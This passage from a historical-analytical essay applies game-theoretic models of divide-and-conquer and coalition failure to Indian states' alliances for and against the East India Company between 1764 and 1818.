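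Let φ be the probability that the second victim is next, given the attack on the first. Staying out costs it φl on average and joining costs p2l + d, so it stays out if

φ ≤ (p2l + d) / l

which is .6 with these numbers. An attacker that expects no joint resistance strikes the first victim if b1 is at least c, and goes on to the second if b2 is at least c. Suppose that b1 and b2 are the larger and the smaller of two independent draws, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Then φ = (1 − c)/(1 + c), which equals .6 when c is .25. That is the critical cost.

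| Cost of an attack | φ | The second victim | Chance that the first is attacked | Chance that the second is attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .10 | .82 | Joins | .50 | .50 |
| .20 | .67 | Joins | 0 | 0 |
| Just above .25 | .60 | Stays out | .94 | .56 |
| .40 | .43 | Stays out | .84 | .36 |
| .80 | .11 | Stays out | .36 | .04 |

Raising the cost of an attack, whether in money, reputation or moral standing, deters attackers only up to a point. Raising it from .20 to just above .25 increases the chance of an attack from zero to 94 per cent. When the cost is low, most attackers that would strike the first victim would also strike the second, so the second has good reason to join the fight. When the cost is high, the second victim can suppose that this attacker had some special reason to strike the first. It therefore stays out, the first victim surrenders rather than fight alone, and attackers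 no longer have to fear a joint war.

Costs above .25 make division possible but not certain. In this example, the two victims can still deter every attack if both expect to resist together. The table shows the outcome that is best for the attacker. Che and colleagues also describe an intermediate case, with the same sudden jump at the critical cost, in which the attacker cannot be sure of the response. In that case, at a cost of .30, the chance of an attack is about 80 per cent, and roughly one attack in five meets joint resistance.

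This suggests that Pitt's India Act of 1784 could have discouraged Indian rulers from helping each other. The Act gave the Company's officials more reason to avoid unprovoked wars, so a ruler who knew about it might have been reassured that any later war had a particular cause, and been less willing to help the victim. Whether any ruler reasoned like this cannot be determined from the model and would need historical evidence.

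A public quarrel with the first victim has a similar effect. At a cost of .24, φ is about .61 and the second victim joins. If everyone knows that the attacker gains an extra .10 from the first victim, perhaps because of a disputed district, φ drops to about .59 and the second stays out. An attacker therefore benefits from making its grievance sound special, as Hitler did over the ethnic Germans of the Sudetenland. Its victims need to persuade others that the attack is part of a larger plan, which is easier when the attacker would want all of them for the same reasons.

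A neutrality treaty with the attacker can make both victims less safe. At a cost of .20, joint resistance deters every attack. If the second victim then signs a neutrality treaty with the attacker, with a penalty of .10 for either side that breaks it, the attacker will strike the second victim only if b2 is at least .30. φ therefore falls from .67 to about .51, while the cost of joining the first victim's fight rises from .60 to .70, so the second victim stays out. The chance of an attack rises from zero to 96 per cent for the first victim and from zero to 49 per cent for the second, which signed the treaty for its own safety. Che and colleagues compare this with the German–Soviet pact of 1939. A subsidiary alliance restricted a ruler more than a neutrality treaty would.

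A defence treaty between the two victims instead penalises a victim that abandons its partner. At a cost of .40, φ is only .43, and the second victim would rather stay out. A penalty of more than .17 is enough to make it join, and the chance of an attack then falls from 84 per cent to zero. The treaty works without convincing the second victim that it is in more danger than it thought. But someone has to impose the penalty, and the three states had the same difficulty with their bonds.

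Protecting later victims can leave the first one exposed. Che and colleagues add a third victim that might help the second if the second is attacked. In their example for this case, joint resistance costs .25, φ is one third, and the attack cost is .50, so the second victim would normally help the first. But if it has even a one-in-three chance of getting help later, it does better to wait. In India, a ruler who counted on Maratha support against a future attack would have had less reason to save Mysore.

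In the main version of the model, the attacker can move on to the second victim even after losing to the first. If it instead has to win the first war before starting the next, the second victim has another reason to wait, since it may hope that the first will stop the attacker, and the critical cost drops from .25 to about .14. This is close to buck-passing, except that the bystander is also unsure whether the attacker intends to attack it.

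Bystanders prone to wishful thinking stay out even more readily, as do those who imagine neutrality will earn them the attacker's goodwill. In 1940, the Netherlands and Belgium hoped that staying out of the war would keep them safe, but Germany invaded both. In the model, staying neutral without a treaty does not reduce the attacker's gain from a later conquest.

Che and colleagues discuss India in only one sentence, suggesting that each Indian state had an incentive to treat British intervention elsewhere as a local dispute. They cite only *Encyclopaedia Britannica* for the history and do not test the idea. It is most plausible for the early decades, when the Company had fought few wars, each with its own pretext, and much less plausible by 1803. In the model, the second victim can also only stay out or help the first. Like buck-passing, the model therefore fits poorly with the war of 1790,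 in which the bystanders joined the Company's attack.

### Fighting in pieces

Park and Tegmark leave the opponent's motives aside and ask how much a side loses by being divided. One movement has m parts and its opponent has n, and the opponent is s times as strong in total. They fight a series of battles, each between one part of either side. The movement wins each battle with probability 1/(1 + sm/n), because dividing the same strength among more parts makes each part weaker. A win moves the front line one step forward and a loss moves it one step back. The movement wins the whole conflict if it gets n steps ahead of where it started, and loses if it falls m steps behind. Writing x for sm/n, its overall chance of winning is

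q = (1 − x^m) / (1 − x^(m+n))

unless x is 1, when the chance is m/(m + n). The table uses an opponent four times as strong as the movement. Its third column gives the opponent ten parts and its last column only one.

| Parts in the movement | Chance of winning one battle, opponent in ten parts | Chance of winning overall, opponent in ten parts | Chance of winning overall, united opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
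| 1 | .71 | .60 | .20 |
| 2 | .56 | .39 | .12 |
| 3 | .45 | .08 | .08 |
| 4 | .38 | .01 | .06 |

Against ten scattered opponents who are four times as strong in total, a united movement has a 60 per cent chance of winning, but a movement split into four has only a 1 per cent chance. Against a single opponent of the same total strength, unity raises the chance of winning only from about 6 per cent to 20. The large drop in the first case therefore depends on the opposing side being badly divided too. The Company fits neither column of the table well, because it was one organisation with three separate armies, at Calcutta, Madras and Bombay, and it survived defeats that would have ended the conflict for the table's single opponent.

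In this model, a divided movement sometimes does better than a united one. If the two sides are equally strong and the opponent has ten parts, a united movement wins 90 per cent of the time, while a movement divided into four wins 97 per cent because it can survive more defeats. Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is best only when the opponent is strong enough. The Company met that condition less clearly in 1765, when the Peshwa had more revenue, than in 1800.

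The second half of the model asks whether members will pay for unity. Each pays c now and receives b in every later period if the movement wins, and any of them can veto the plan. A member refuses if

(b/c) × (q1 − q0) / (e^r − 1) < 1

where q1 is the chance of winning with greater unity, q0 is the chance without it, and r is the rate at which the member discounts the future. Take the move from two parts to one against the ten-part opponent, which raises the chance from .39 to .60. A member who marks down the future by about 9 per cent a period agrees if b is at least .47 of c. One who marks it down by half agrees only if b is at least 4.7 times c.

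Park and Tegmark call the second member myopic and use the same formula to describe four more weaknesses. Naive members underestimate how much defeat would hurt them, so they see b as small. Collaborators expect to gain from their own side's defeat, which makes b negative, and they would veto unity even if it required no sacrifice. Defeatists think s is very high. If s were 20, even a united movement would have about one chance in 2,000 of winning, so they will not make sacrifices to unite. Complacent members think s is very low. If s were 0.4, a united movement would win 96 per cent of the time and a movement split in two would win 99 per cent, so they see nothing to gain from uniting.

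The evidence for these weaknesses is thin. Park and Tegmark quote remarks by people in the AI industry that could encourage each weakness, such as Andrew Ng's comparison of worrying about AI with worrying about overpopulation on Mars. They acknowledge that such remarks do not prove an intention to divide anyone. Nor are the remarks evidence that listeners believed them. The military examples are selected illustrations. In 1796 Napoleon used 38,000 men to defeat 52,000 Piedmontese and Austrians separately, and in the Second World War 36,000 British troops routed 150,000 Italians in North Africa. A fair test would also have to count divided armies that won and united ones that lost. Their remaining case, the Ottoman defeat of 1912, is as much an example of a successful coalition, since the winners were four Balkan states that had agreed to fight together.

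For India, the more serious limitation is that nobody in the model makes an offer. The opponent is another movement, which wins or loses battles but cannot pay a member to leave. Collaborators simply believe they will do better if their own side loses. The Company could create that belief by promising a ruler his neighbour's land, then withdraw the promise later. The model could represent the ruler's belief as a negative b, but it does not explain how much the Company would have to offer or which ruler it would approach first.

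### What the victims know

In the simplest version of separate offers, the three states know the Company's aim, what victory is worth to each party and how many of them must sign for the Company to win. Warning them about the Company would achieve nothing, because they already know the danger. They need a way to punish whoever leaves first, or a rule that the Company must treat them all alike. When the Company makes its offers in sequence, they also need to know what their neighbours have accepted. Indian courts could learn some of this from their envoys to one another, but probably not the terms of every secret article.

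The second victim in Che and colleagues' model knows less. It knows the cost of an attack and how likely different motives are, and it draws the correct conclusion from what it sees, but it cannot see the attacker's actual motive. If the first victim could prove that the attacker wanted both of them, the second would join without any bond or treaty. But the first victim would warn of this even if the attacker's quarrel were only with it, so the second has reason to discount the warning.

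In Park and Tegmark's model, members of the movement can be wrong about almost everything, including how strong the opponent is and whether its victory would hurt them. A complacent member who learns that the opponent is four times as strong has a reason to unite with the others, but one who comes to believe that it is 20 times as strong has a reason to give up. Someone trying to rally such a movement therefore has to persuade members that the opponent is dangerous but can still be beaten.

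An Indian ruler who stayed out because he thought the Company's latest war was just about a debt or a disputed throne was in the position of the bystander in Che and colleagues' model. A ruler who expected the Company to rule everyone but signed a treaty anyway was closer to the three states. His choice depended on what the treaty gave him and whether he thought anyone else would fight.

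## The record of alliances for and against the Company, 1764–1818

Indian rulers did fight the Company together. Excluding the war of 1790–92, the Company had seven main conflicts with Indian states between 1764 and 1818. In five of them, at least two substantial powers opposed it at once. The longest of these alliances lasted a little over two years, and the others broke up within months. The main puzzle is therefore why they ended so soon.

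The evidence about motives is uneven. Many Maratha letters survive, but English-language accounts of Hyderabad's decisions rely largely on what Company officials wrote and on Victorian historians who tended to admire those officials.

### Two short alliances, 1764–69

By the 1760s the Company was used to making and unmaking rulers. *The History of European International Law from a Global Perspective* (Kemme 2014) traces the Company's first territories to its support for claimants in disputed successions in the south, and describes how the Company won over Mir Jafar before Plassey. A go-between named Omichund threatened to reveal the plot with Mir Jafar unless he received 5 per cent of the captured treasure. Robert Clive, the Company's commander, proposed two treaties, a real one and a false one that promised Omichund his money. When an admiral refused to sign the false treaty, the plotters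 forged his signature.

In 1760 the Company replaced Mir Jafar with Mir Kasim, and three years later it drove Mir Kasim out after a quarrel over its employees' untaxed private trade. He fled to Awadh, whose nawab, Shuja-ud-Daula, agreed to fight for him in return for a monthly payment. The Mughal emperor, Shah Alam, who was living under Shuja's protection, joined them. The Company had put Mir Jafar back on the throne, and he took its side. The Marathas were still recovering from Panipat and did not take part.

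The allies quarrelled over money. When Mir Kasim stopped paying, Shuja seized his treasure and expelled him from the camp shortly before the battle of Buxar in October 1764. The emperor, whose men did little fighting, went over to the British soon after the defeat. Shuja fought the Company again in 1765 with help from a Maratha chief, Malhar Rao Holkar, and lost. The Company then gave him back most of Awadh for 5 million rupees (very roughly £500,000).

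Walt's theory explains why Shuja fought at first, when he had allies and a chance of winning, and why he later submitted. But he also hoped to gain territory in Bihar, so the alliance was partly opportunistic, and it suffered when the gains did not come.

Profit explains more of what Hyderabad did next. In 1766 the Nizam let the Company take over a stretch of his coast in exchange for tribute and a promise of troops, and in 1767 he joined the Company and the Marathas in an attack on Haidar Ali. The Marathas reached Mysore first, accepted a large payment from Haidar and went home. Haidar then won over the Nizam, and in September the two fought the Company together. They lost two battles, and with a Company force from Bengal threatening Hyderabad from the coast, the Nizam made a separate peace in February 1768, now calling Haidar a usurper.

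In about a year, the Nizam went from being the Company's partner to joining Haidar and then back to the Company. He would hardly have allied with both if he had been trying to oppose whichever he feared more. He seems to have gone wherever the terms and prospects looked better, like the states Schweller calls jackals.

Haidar fought on alone and did surprisingly well. In 1769 he rode to the outskirts of Madras and obtained a treaty in which he and the Company each promised to help the other if attacked. The Marathas invaded Mysore the following year, and the Company sent him nothing. This is a serious problem for the idea that Indian rulers worked with the Company because it kept its promises. Oak and Swamy do call its credibility imperfect, but here the Company failed to help in the very situation the treaty was meant to cover.

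### The combination of 1779–82

The best evidence that Indian states could balance against the Company comes from the years around 1780. The conflict began at Poona, where the Company's Bombay government tried to replace the infant Peshwa with Raghunath Rao. It signed a treaty with Raghunath Rao in 1775, abandoned him in 1776 on orders from Calcutta, and signed a second treaty with him in 1778. In January 1779, at Wadgaon, the army it had sent to install him surrendered its gains.

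Meanwhile the government in Madras had also offended the Nizam and Haidar. It had negotiated with the Nizam's brother for the district of Guntur behind the Nizam's back, and had stopped paying the Nizam the tribute it owed him. It had also captured Mahé, a French port through which Haidar received supplies. In Che, Huang and Lim's model, bystanders stay out when they believe that the attacker has a special quarrel with its first victim. That was hard to believe now that the Company's three governments had quarrelled with nearly everybody.

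Early in 1780, Nana Fadnavis, the minister who ruled for the infant Peshwa, warned Haidar in a letter that the English meant to subdue Poona, Nagpur, Mysore and Hyderabad one at a time, using each against the others. Historians usually quote the letter in English translation. Nana may have exaggerated, since he wanted Haidar's army, but he also made a concession to get it. *From 1779 to 1782*, a chapter of James Grant Duff's history of the Marathas, records that Haidar had taken control of Maratha territory south of the Krishna river. Nana agreed to let him keep it. A minister who cared mainly about relative gains would not have strengthened an old enemy in this way.

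The plan was for Haidar to invade the Carnatic, the plain around Madras, while Poona and the chiefs Sindhia and Holkar fought the Bombay army. The Nizam would attack the Company's districts on the east coast, and the Bhonsle ruler of Nagpur would invade Bengal. Haidar invaded as planned, and in September 1780 he destroyed a Company force under Colonel Baillie. The defeat still frightened officials in Madras eighteen years later, according to *Lord Wellesley's Administration*, a Victorian British history. The Marathas also held their own in the west. But the Nizam never marched, and the Nagpur army moved slowly to Cuttack, on the coast south-west of Bengal, and stopped there.

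Warren Hastings, the governor-general in Calcutta, dealt with the members one by one.

| Party | What the Company gave | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| Gaekwad, the Maratha chief of Baroda (January 1780) | The Peshwa's lands in northern Gujarat, once conquered | An ally against Poona |
| Hyderabad (from late 1780) | Guntur, returned to the Nizam's brother, and a promise to pay the tribute | The Nizam's army stayed at home |
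| Nagpur (1780–81) | About 16 lakh rupees in gifts, and a loan | No invasion of Bengal, and a route through Orissa for troops going to Madras |
| Sindhia (October 1781) | Most of the lands it had taken from him | His neutrality, and his help in making peace with Poona |
| Poona (Treaty of Salbai, May 1782) | Nearly all its conquests since 1776, and the end of its support for Raghunath Rao | Peace, and a Maratha promise to make Haidar give up his own conquests |

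The payments to Nagpur totalled about £160,000, a small fraction of Bengal's yearly revenue. Nagpur's ruler was also reluctant to fight. British records suggest that the Bhonsle court told Hastings about the plan while its army was on the march, and explained that it had joined under pressure from Poona.

Sindhia was closer to being a pivotal party. He had some of the best Maratha troops, and Poona could not easily continue without him. Company forces had captured his fortress of Gwalior in August 1780 and beaten him again in 1781, so he had reason to want peace, but he also gained from arranging it. He guaranteed the Treaty of Salbai, received the port of Broach, and was then free to build his own power around Delhi. Nana delayed ratifying the treaty until December 1782, the month Haidar died, which suggests he was reluctant to abandon Mysore while it might still win. Tipu fought on without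 the Marathas until 1784.

Nana's letter, the land he conceded to Haidar and the division of tasks suggest a real coalition. They are hard to explain as a coincidence of several rulers being angry with the Company at once, although the Nizam's conduct fits that reading. The episode also counts against the popular explanations that religion kept Indian rulers apart and that they did not understand the Company's method. A Brahmin minister allied with two Muslim rulers, and at least one of the leaders in 1780 understood the method. Free-riding explains why the Nizam and Nagpur did so little, but the Company still had to make concessions to keep them idle, and it needed separate deals to end the war in the west.

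Still, the coalition had some success. The Company gave back most of what it had taken from the Marathas and did not fight them again for two decades.

### Kharda and the neutral Company

Mahadji Sindhia, who had helped to end the combination, later wanted to form another. According to *The Administration of Lord Cornwallis*, another older British history, he distrusted any alliance with the English against a rival, even Tipu, and by the early 1790s he was aiming to form a combination against the English. The other Maratha chiefs were as alarmed by him as the British were. He had seized land around Delhi, defeated Holkar and built a large army on European lines. The chiefs had the sort of fear that Grieco describes, since a victory under Mahadji's leadership might have left them with a new master. It is not clear how far his plans had gone when he died in 1794.

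The Marathas did unite the following year, but against Hyderabad. After the Mysore war of 1790–92, the governor-general, Lord Cornwallis, had proposed that the Company, the Nizam and the Marathas guarantee one another's territory against Tipu. The Nizam accepted eagerly. According to the British, the Marathas refused because they were planning to plunder him, and their later behaviour bears this out. A Mughal grant of 1719 had given the Marathas a claim to a share of revenue across the Deccan and the right to station their own collectors in Hyderabad's lands (O'Hanlon 2020, *Entrepreneurs in diplomacy*). The two states fought over these claims for the rest of the century.

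In March 1795 the Peshwa's army and all the leading Maratha chiefs defeated the Nizam at Kharda. The Nizam had asked the Company for help, but the governor-general, Sir John Shore, refused him even the British troops he was paying for. Shore had legal grounds, since Parliament had forbidden most offensive wars and guarantees, and the Company had lent the Nizam troops on condition that he never used them against its allies, who included the Marathas. The Nizam then turned to his French officers and enlarged their corps to 14,000 men.

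Kharda partly answers a question raised by Che and colleagues' model, whether Pitt's India Act made Indian rulers less willing to help one another. No ruler is known to have reasoned that way. But by keeping the Company out of a war between two of its recent partners, the Act gave one of them, the Marathas, a chance to attack the other. *Lord Wellesley's Administration* adds that Indian princes took British restraint for weakness and remarked that the Company's moon was "already in the wane". The only source for this remark is British, and it helps to justify the aggressive policy that followed. If it is accurate, some rulers were more uncertain about whether the Company would last than about what it wanted.

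### How subsidiary alliances worked

Lord Wellesley, who became governor-general in 1798, brought the new policy. His main instrument was the subsidiary alliance. *The Governor-Generalship of Lord Wellesley*, a British imperial history, describes how it had developed in stages. At first the Company lent troops to an Indian ruler for his own war. Then it fought its own wars alongside Indian allies, but found these allies unreliable. It therefore asked for money instead of men, which it used to raise and train regiments under its own officers. Rulers often paid late, so the Company finally asked them to hand over land whose taxes would cover the cost.

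In Europe, Britain subsidized Austria and Russia, which commanded their own soldiers, whereas in India, Awadh and Hyderabad paid for soldiers whom the British commanded. An Indian ruler who signed a subsidiary alliance saved the expense of a large and sometimes mutinous army, but he then depended on a foreign army stationed in his territory, whose commander took orders from Calcutta.

A ruler who signed also lost the ability to join anyone else. Wellesley wrote in a despatch that he designed the treaties to keep Indian states from "forming any confederacy hazardous to the security of the British Empire". The ruler conducted his foreign relations through the Company's Resident, its permanent envoy at his court. The historian Michael Fisher, whom O'Hanlon cites, found that Residents gradually excluded Indian envoys from the exchange of information between courts. *Empire of Influence* (2023)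 describes such allies as independent in name but subordinate in practice. It also notes that distance and distrust often divided the Company's own officials at the Residencies.

In 1798 Wellesley proposed alliances to four rulers within a few months. Their answers are useful to compare because all four faced the same Company.

The Nizam of Hyderabad accepted. He agreed to pay 24 lakh rupees a year for a British-commanded force of 6,000 men with artillery, and to disband his French-officered corps. The Company promised to protect him from unjust claims by the Peshwa. *Lord Wellesley's Administration* reports that the Nizam disliked such a close tie with the most formidable power in India. His chief minister admitted the danger but argued that the state was defenceless, and that it was better to depend on a power known for good faith than to be exposed to both Tipu and the Marathas. When the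 troops arrived in October, the court spent nine days looking for ways out of the agreement, until the Resident threatened to hold the Nizam responsible for a breach of faith.

The Peshwa, Baji Rao, declined. Sindhia already dominated him and he might have welcomed a rescuer, but the treaty would have made the British the judges of his claims on Hyderabad, which were a source of Maratha income and a pretext for future wars. The same clause had made the offer attractive to the Nizam. Nana, back in office, advised the Peshwa to evade the offer. Daulat Rao Sindhia, Mahadji's successor, who had 40,000 men trained on European lines and 464 guns, turned down a defensive league against the Afghans. The ruler of Nagpur was friendly but did not want to get entangled.

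The one ruler who signed was the weakest, and he had lost a war to his neighbours three years earlier. His decision fits both Walt's account of bandwagoning from weakness and balancing against the Marathas, and the minister's reported argument contains both ideas. The minister's remark about good faith is the most direct support in these years for Oak and Swamy's explanation, although it was reported by a British writer and is hard to reconcile with the Company's refusal to help in 1795. Perhaps he meant only that the Company was more reliable than the alternatives.

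The Company's allies soon had to give up land for its protection. In 1800 the Nizam ceded his share of the land taken from Mysore to pay for a larger Company force. In 1801 Wellesley pressed the nawab of Awadh, who was behind with his payments, into handing over his frontier provinces, after which Company territory surrounded the rest of Awadh. These allies paid the Company because each wanted protection from a neighbour and could not get it elsewhere, whereas in the models of separate offers the strong party pays its partners.

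### The fall of Mysore, 1799

Tipu Sultan had asked the French for an alliance to expel the British from India. He received about a hundred men from Mauritius, and the Company went to war with him after the French governor there published his request. Hyderabad's troops joined the Company's invasion. The Peshwa promised the Company an army and ordered one to assemble, but it never marched. Sindhia openly criticised the idea of Marathas helping the English destroy Mysore, but no Maratha power helped Tipu.

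This decision looks more like buck-passing than any other the Marathas made. Poona stayed on good terms with the Company, did no fighting and had some reason to think that Mysore would hold out, as it had in the 1780s. When Tipu's capital fell in May 1799, a buck-passer should have been alarmed, and Nana apparently was. Historians of the period quote him as writing that with Tipu gone, Poona would be the next victim.

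Despite this alarm, neither the Peshwa nor Sindhia built an alliance against the Company. The Peshwa did refuse the Company's offer of a share of Mysore's land, which came with conditions that would have tied him more closely to the Company. His refusal counts against bandwagoning for profit as an explanation, at least in his case, since he could have gained territory without fighting. Nana died in 1800, and within two years the Maratha leaders were at war with one another.

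### Bassein and the wars of 1803–05

Yashwant Rao Holkar, an able cavalry commander, was fighting Sindhia for supremacy, and the Peshwa, Baji Rao, had executed Holkar's brother. In October 1802 Holkar defeated the combined armies of Sindhia and the Peshwa outside Poona. Baji Rao fled to the coast and, on 31 December, signed the Treaty of Bassein, on much the same terms he had refused four years earlier. He accepted a permanent British force, ceded land to pay for it, and put his foreign relations and his claims on Hyderabad under British control.

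The Company was no less dangerous than before, so Walt's theory fits this case only if we count Holkar as the greater threat. Steven David's argument about insecure rulers seems closer to the truth, since Baji Rao's immediate danger came from a rival at home. Wellesley feared that if one chief won control of the Maratha state, or several combined to overthrow the Peshwa, a coalition against the British would follow, and he acted while the chiefs were still fighting each other.

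The treaty left the other chiefs in little doubt about the Company's aims. If uncertainty had been holding them back, they should now have resisted. Two of them, Sindhia and Raghuji Bhonsle of Nagpur, did join forces in 1803. They tried hard to bring in Holkar and offered to recognise his possessions, but he took his army home to central India. Hyderabad, Mysore, Baroda and the Peshwa were all allied by treaty with the Company.

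Holkar's abstention is the clearest available test of buck-passing, because he had a large army, knew what had happened to Mysore, and could see two other chiefs preparing to fight. If he was passing the buck, we would expect him to have stepped in when Sindhia began to collapse. In 1803 Sindhia lost Delhi on 11 September, a costly battle at Assaye on 23 September, and most of his remaining northern infantry at Laswari on 1 November. Holkar still did not intervene, and in December Bhonsle and then Sindhia made separate treaties, surrendering a great deal of land.

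So the prediction fails, unless news travelled too slowly or Holkar misjudged how long Sindhia could last. Holkar had some time to react, since the battle of Laswari came almost two months before Sindhia made peace. Rivalry explains his behaviour better. Sindhia's defeat removed a rival who had been trying to destroy Holkar and who might have been free to try again after a victory.

Some evidence also suggests that Holkar had good reason to distrust his would-be partners. Historians of the Marathas report a letter in which Sindhia told the Peshwa that they should appear to satisfy Holkar's demands and take revenge on him after the war. The Peshwa's brother is said to have obtained the letter, which then reached Holkar through General Arthur Wellesley, the governor-general's brother. That route makes its authenticity doubtful, but even a forgery could have deepened Holkar's distrust, since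 he already had cause to believe what it said. Arthur Wellesley also assured him that the British would leave him alone if he stayed quiet.

In April 1804, about four months after the other chiefs made peace, the Company went to war with Holkar, who now wanted allies himself. He drove a British column back across central India, inflicting heavy losses, besieged Delhi, and allied with the raja of Bharatpur, whose fortress withstood four assaults. Sindhia, by then formally the Company's ally, considered joining him but did not. Bhonsle stayed out of the war. London recalled Wellesley because the war had become so expensive, and at the end of 1805 Holkar got fairly lenient terms.

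Early in 1806 Holkar complained in a letter to a member of the Bhonsle family that Sindhia had failed him, that Nagpur had broken its promise to advance into Bengal, and that the Maratha chiefs had all become self-seekers. The letter describes a collective-action problem well, but Holkar wrote it after losing and left out his own conduct in 1803.

Thompson's *The Making of the Indian Princes* treats this war as the one that subordinated the Indian powers to the Company, whose supremacy afterwards "merely waited for the name".

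### The partial rising of 1817–18

By 1817 British-commanded troops were stationed near both Poona and Nagpur, and a new governor-general, Lord Hastings, was assembling more than 100,000 men in central India. He said the army was for suppressing the Pindaris, bands of mounted raiders, but it was also large enough to deal with the Maratha chiefs. In June he had forced a harsher treaty on the Peshwa.

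Baji Rao attacked the British outside Poona on 5 November and failed. On the same day Sindhia, with Company armies closing in, signed a treaty promising to cooperate against the Pindaris. Amir Khan, a commander who had long fought alongside Holkar's family, agreed to disband most of his army in return for a small state of his own. The ruler of Nagpur rose three weeks after Baji Rao and lost. Holkar's government had passed to a regent, Tulsi Bai, who wanted to negotiate. Her officers killed her on 20 December and lost a battle to the British the next day.

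Three Maratha powers fought the Company within seven weeks, but no two of their armies fought side by side. All of them must have known its aims. Sindhia seems to have submitted because he was weak, and Amir Khan made an ordinary separate deal. By the time the others resisted, the subsidiary system had taken away most of their means of preparing together, with a British Resident watching each court and a British force within reach of it.

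### The alignments in one table

| Episode | Opposed the Company | Sided with it | Stayed out or left | Explanation that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buxar, 1764–65 | Awadh, Mir Kasim, the emperor; one Maratha chief in 1765 | Mir Jafar's Bengal | Other Marathas, Hyderabad, Mysore | Balancing against threat, then submission from weakness |
| First Mysore war, 1767–69 | Mysore; Hyderabad for about six months | Hyderabad at the start | Marathas, after Haidar paid them | Bandwagoning for profit (Hyderabad) |
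| Combination of 1779–82 | Poona, Sindhia, Holkar, Mysore | Baroda | Hyderabad and Nagpur; Sindhia from 1781 | Balancing, undone by separate deals |
| Kharda, 1795 | Nobody; the Marathas attacked Hyderabad | Nobody | The Company | Older rivalry over revenue |
| Offers of 1798 | Nobody openly | Hyderabad | Poona, Sindhia, Nagpur | Weakness, and fear of the Marathas (Hyderabad) |
| Fall of Mysore, 1799 | Mysore | Hyderabad | All the Marathas | Buck-passing (Poona) |
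| Bassein, 1802 | Nobody yet | The Peshwa | Sindhia, Holkar, Nagpur | A rival at home |
| War of 1803 | Sindhia, Nagpur | The Peshwa, Hyderabad, Mysore, Baroda | Holkar | Relative gains and distrust |
| War of 1804–05 | Holkar, Bharatpur | The same four, and Sindhia in name | Nagpur | Weakness after defeat |
| Rising of 1817–18 | The Peshwa, Nagpur, Holkar | Hyderabad, Mysore, Baroda | Sindhia | Submission under military pressure (Sindhia) |

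The last column involves judgement, and another reader could reasonably code some rows differently. The third column also changes meaning partway down. Hyderabad chose its side in 1767. By 1803 it had a British force in its territory and no foreign policy of its own, and Mysore had a child ruler whom the Company had put on the throne. Counting them as two more states that preferred bandwagoning would count the same British victories twice.

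### Whether the Marathas were one state

The table lists the Maratha chiefs separately, though historians disagree about whether it should. British writers long described the Marathas as a loose confederacy. *The Administration of Lord Cornwallis* argues that the commanders of separate armies naturally carved out domains for themselves, and that their jealousy hampered common action. If that account is right, the Marathas had a collective-action problem among themselves before they dealt with Mysore or Hyderabad.

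Vendell's 2018 Columbia University dissertation, *Scribes and the Vocation of Politics in the Maratha Empire, 1708-1818*, calls "confederacy" the Company's pejorative label for the Maratha Empire and describes a decentralised web of allied governments, held together by officials skilled in negotiation. They settled disputes and made alliances through oaths, treaties, gifts and carefully worded letters. They also built coalitions of several states once they could no longer ignore the Company's dominance. O'Hanlon's work on Maratha envoys supports this picture. Many came from families that had been envoys for generations, and some openly served several employers at a time. The Peshwa's agent to the British Resident at Poona, for example, also reported to the Portuguese in Goa.

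This makes it unlikely that the Marathas failed to unite because they could not communicate, but it does not show that they could hold one another to an agreement. Vendell concentrates on the governments of Satara, Nagpur and Poona, whereas the war of 1803 depended heavily on Sindhia and Holkar, whose quarrel no envoy settled. The British account treats disunity as permanent in Maratha politics, although the chiefs fought together at Wadgaon in 1779 and again at Kharda.

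Schweller's idea of underbalancing fits these changes better than either description. When the leaders at Poona broadly agreed, the Marathas resisted well. Mahadji Sindhia, the young Peshwa, the senior Holkar and Nana Fadnavis all died between 1794 and 1800, and succession disputes followed at Poona and in Holkar's family. The Company made its offer to Baji Rao during these disputes. From 1780, by contrast, Sindhia had held out for more than a year before making a separate peace, and a minister at Poona had still been able to delay ratification.

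## The negotiations before the war of 1790: were the Company's allies short-sighted?

In 1790 the Marathas and Hyderabad sent armies to help the Company attack Mysore. Nana Fadnavis negotiated the alliance for Poona, though ten years earlier he had warned Haidar Ali that the English meant to take the Indian states one at a time. Mysore, which had resisted the Company more stubbornly than any other state, lost half its territory in the war. The decision to help the Company seems easier to call short-sighted than any other made by an Indian ruler.

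Most historians have blamed myopia, which Oak and Swamy define as "the failure to understand the long-term threat represented by the Company". Rajmohan Gandhi writes more bluntly in *Modern South India* that when the French commander Bussy wondered in 1783 whether France could unite the Marathas, Hyderabad and Mysore against the English, Indians "were not interested in allying with one another". Older British histories tend to blame character. Grant Duff, in the chapter *From 1787 to 1792* of his history of the Marathas, complains of "the capricious conduct of the native princes". Both he and *The History of India*, another older British work, accuse the Nizam of duplicity for negotiating with the Company and Tipu Sultan at the same time. That accusation is hard to reconcile with myopia, since a ruler who asks two rival powers for terms is presumably thinking about where each agreement would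 leave him.

Lord Cornwallis, the governor-general, thought Indian rulers could recognise the Company as a threat. Briggs's *The Nizam* (1861) reprints many of his letters. In November 1788 Cornwallis told London why he had waited two years before demanding the district of Guntur from the Nizam. An earlier demand for it, he wrote, had brought the Nizam, the Marathas and Mysore together in "a dangerous confederacy" against the Company, despite their disputes. When he acted, he moved troops close to the district, gave the Nizam little time to consult his neighbours, and kept his purpose from the Maratha chiefs until he was ready.

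### What each court wanted

The Marathas and the Nizam were already Tipu's enemies. In 1786 they had allied to conquer and divide all of Mysore. Tipu did better in most of the fighting, but in 1787 he offered peace and promised 4.5 million rupees in tribute. He then retook the town of Kittur almost as soon as the Maratha army went home, and assembled another army that threatened the Maratha coast. At the end of that year Nana proposed a defensive alliance to Cornwallis, who declined because Pitt's India Act forbade it.

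According to Grant Duff, the Nizam had concluded that his state was the weakest of the four large powers and would disappear unless one of the other three protected it. He feared the Marathas most, because they were next door and claimed a share of his revenue. He preferred Tipu, a fellow Muslim, but a trusted minister, Mir Abdul Kasim, argued for the Company. Mir Abdul Kasim saw that, having surrendered the district of Guntur, the Nizam could ask the Company to meet its own obligations under the treaty of 1768. The treaty, which gave the Company its claim to Guntur, also required it to lend the Nizam two battalions and six guns, pay him tribute, and conquer part of Mysore for him.

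The Nizam sent Mir Abdul Kasim to Calcutta with this request, and sent another envoy to Tipu to propose a permanent union of the two states. Tipu agreed on condition that their families intermarry. The Nizam considered Tipu's family beneath his own, and the talks ended there. Tipu's condition was sensible, since a marriage might have bound the two sides together. The Nizam may have approached Tipu only to get better terms from the Company. If the offer was sincere, Hyderabad came closer to joining Mysore than its later conduct suggests.

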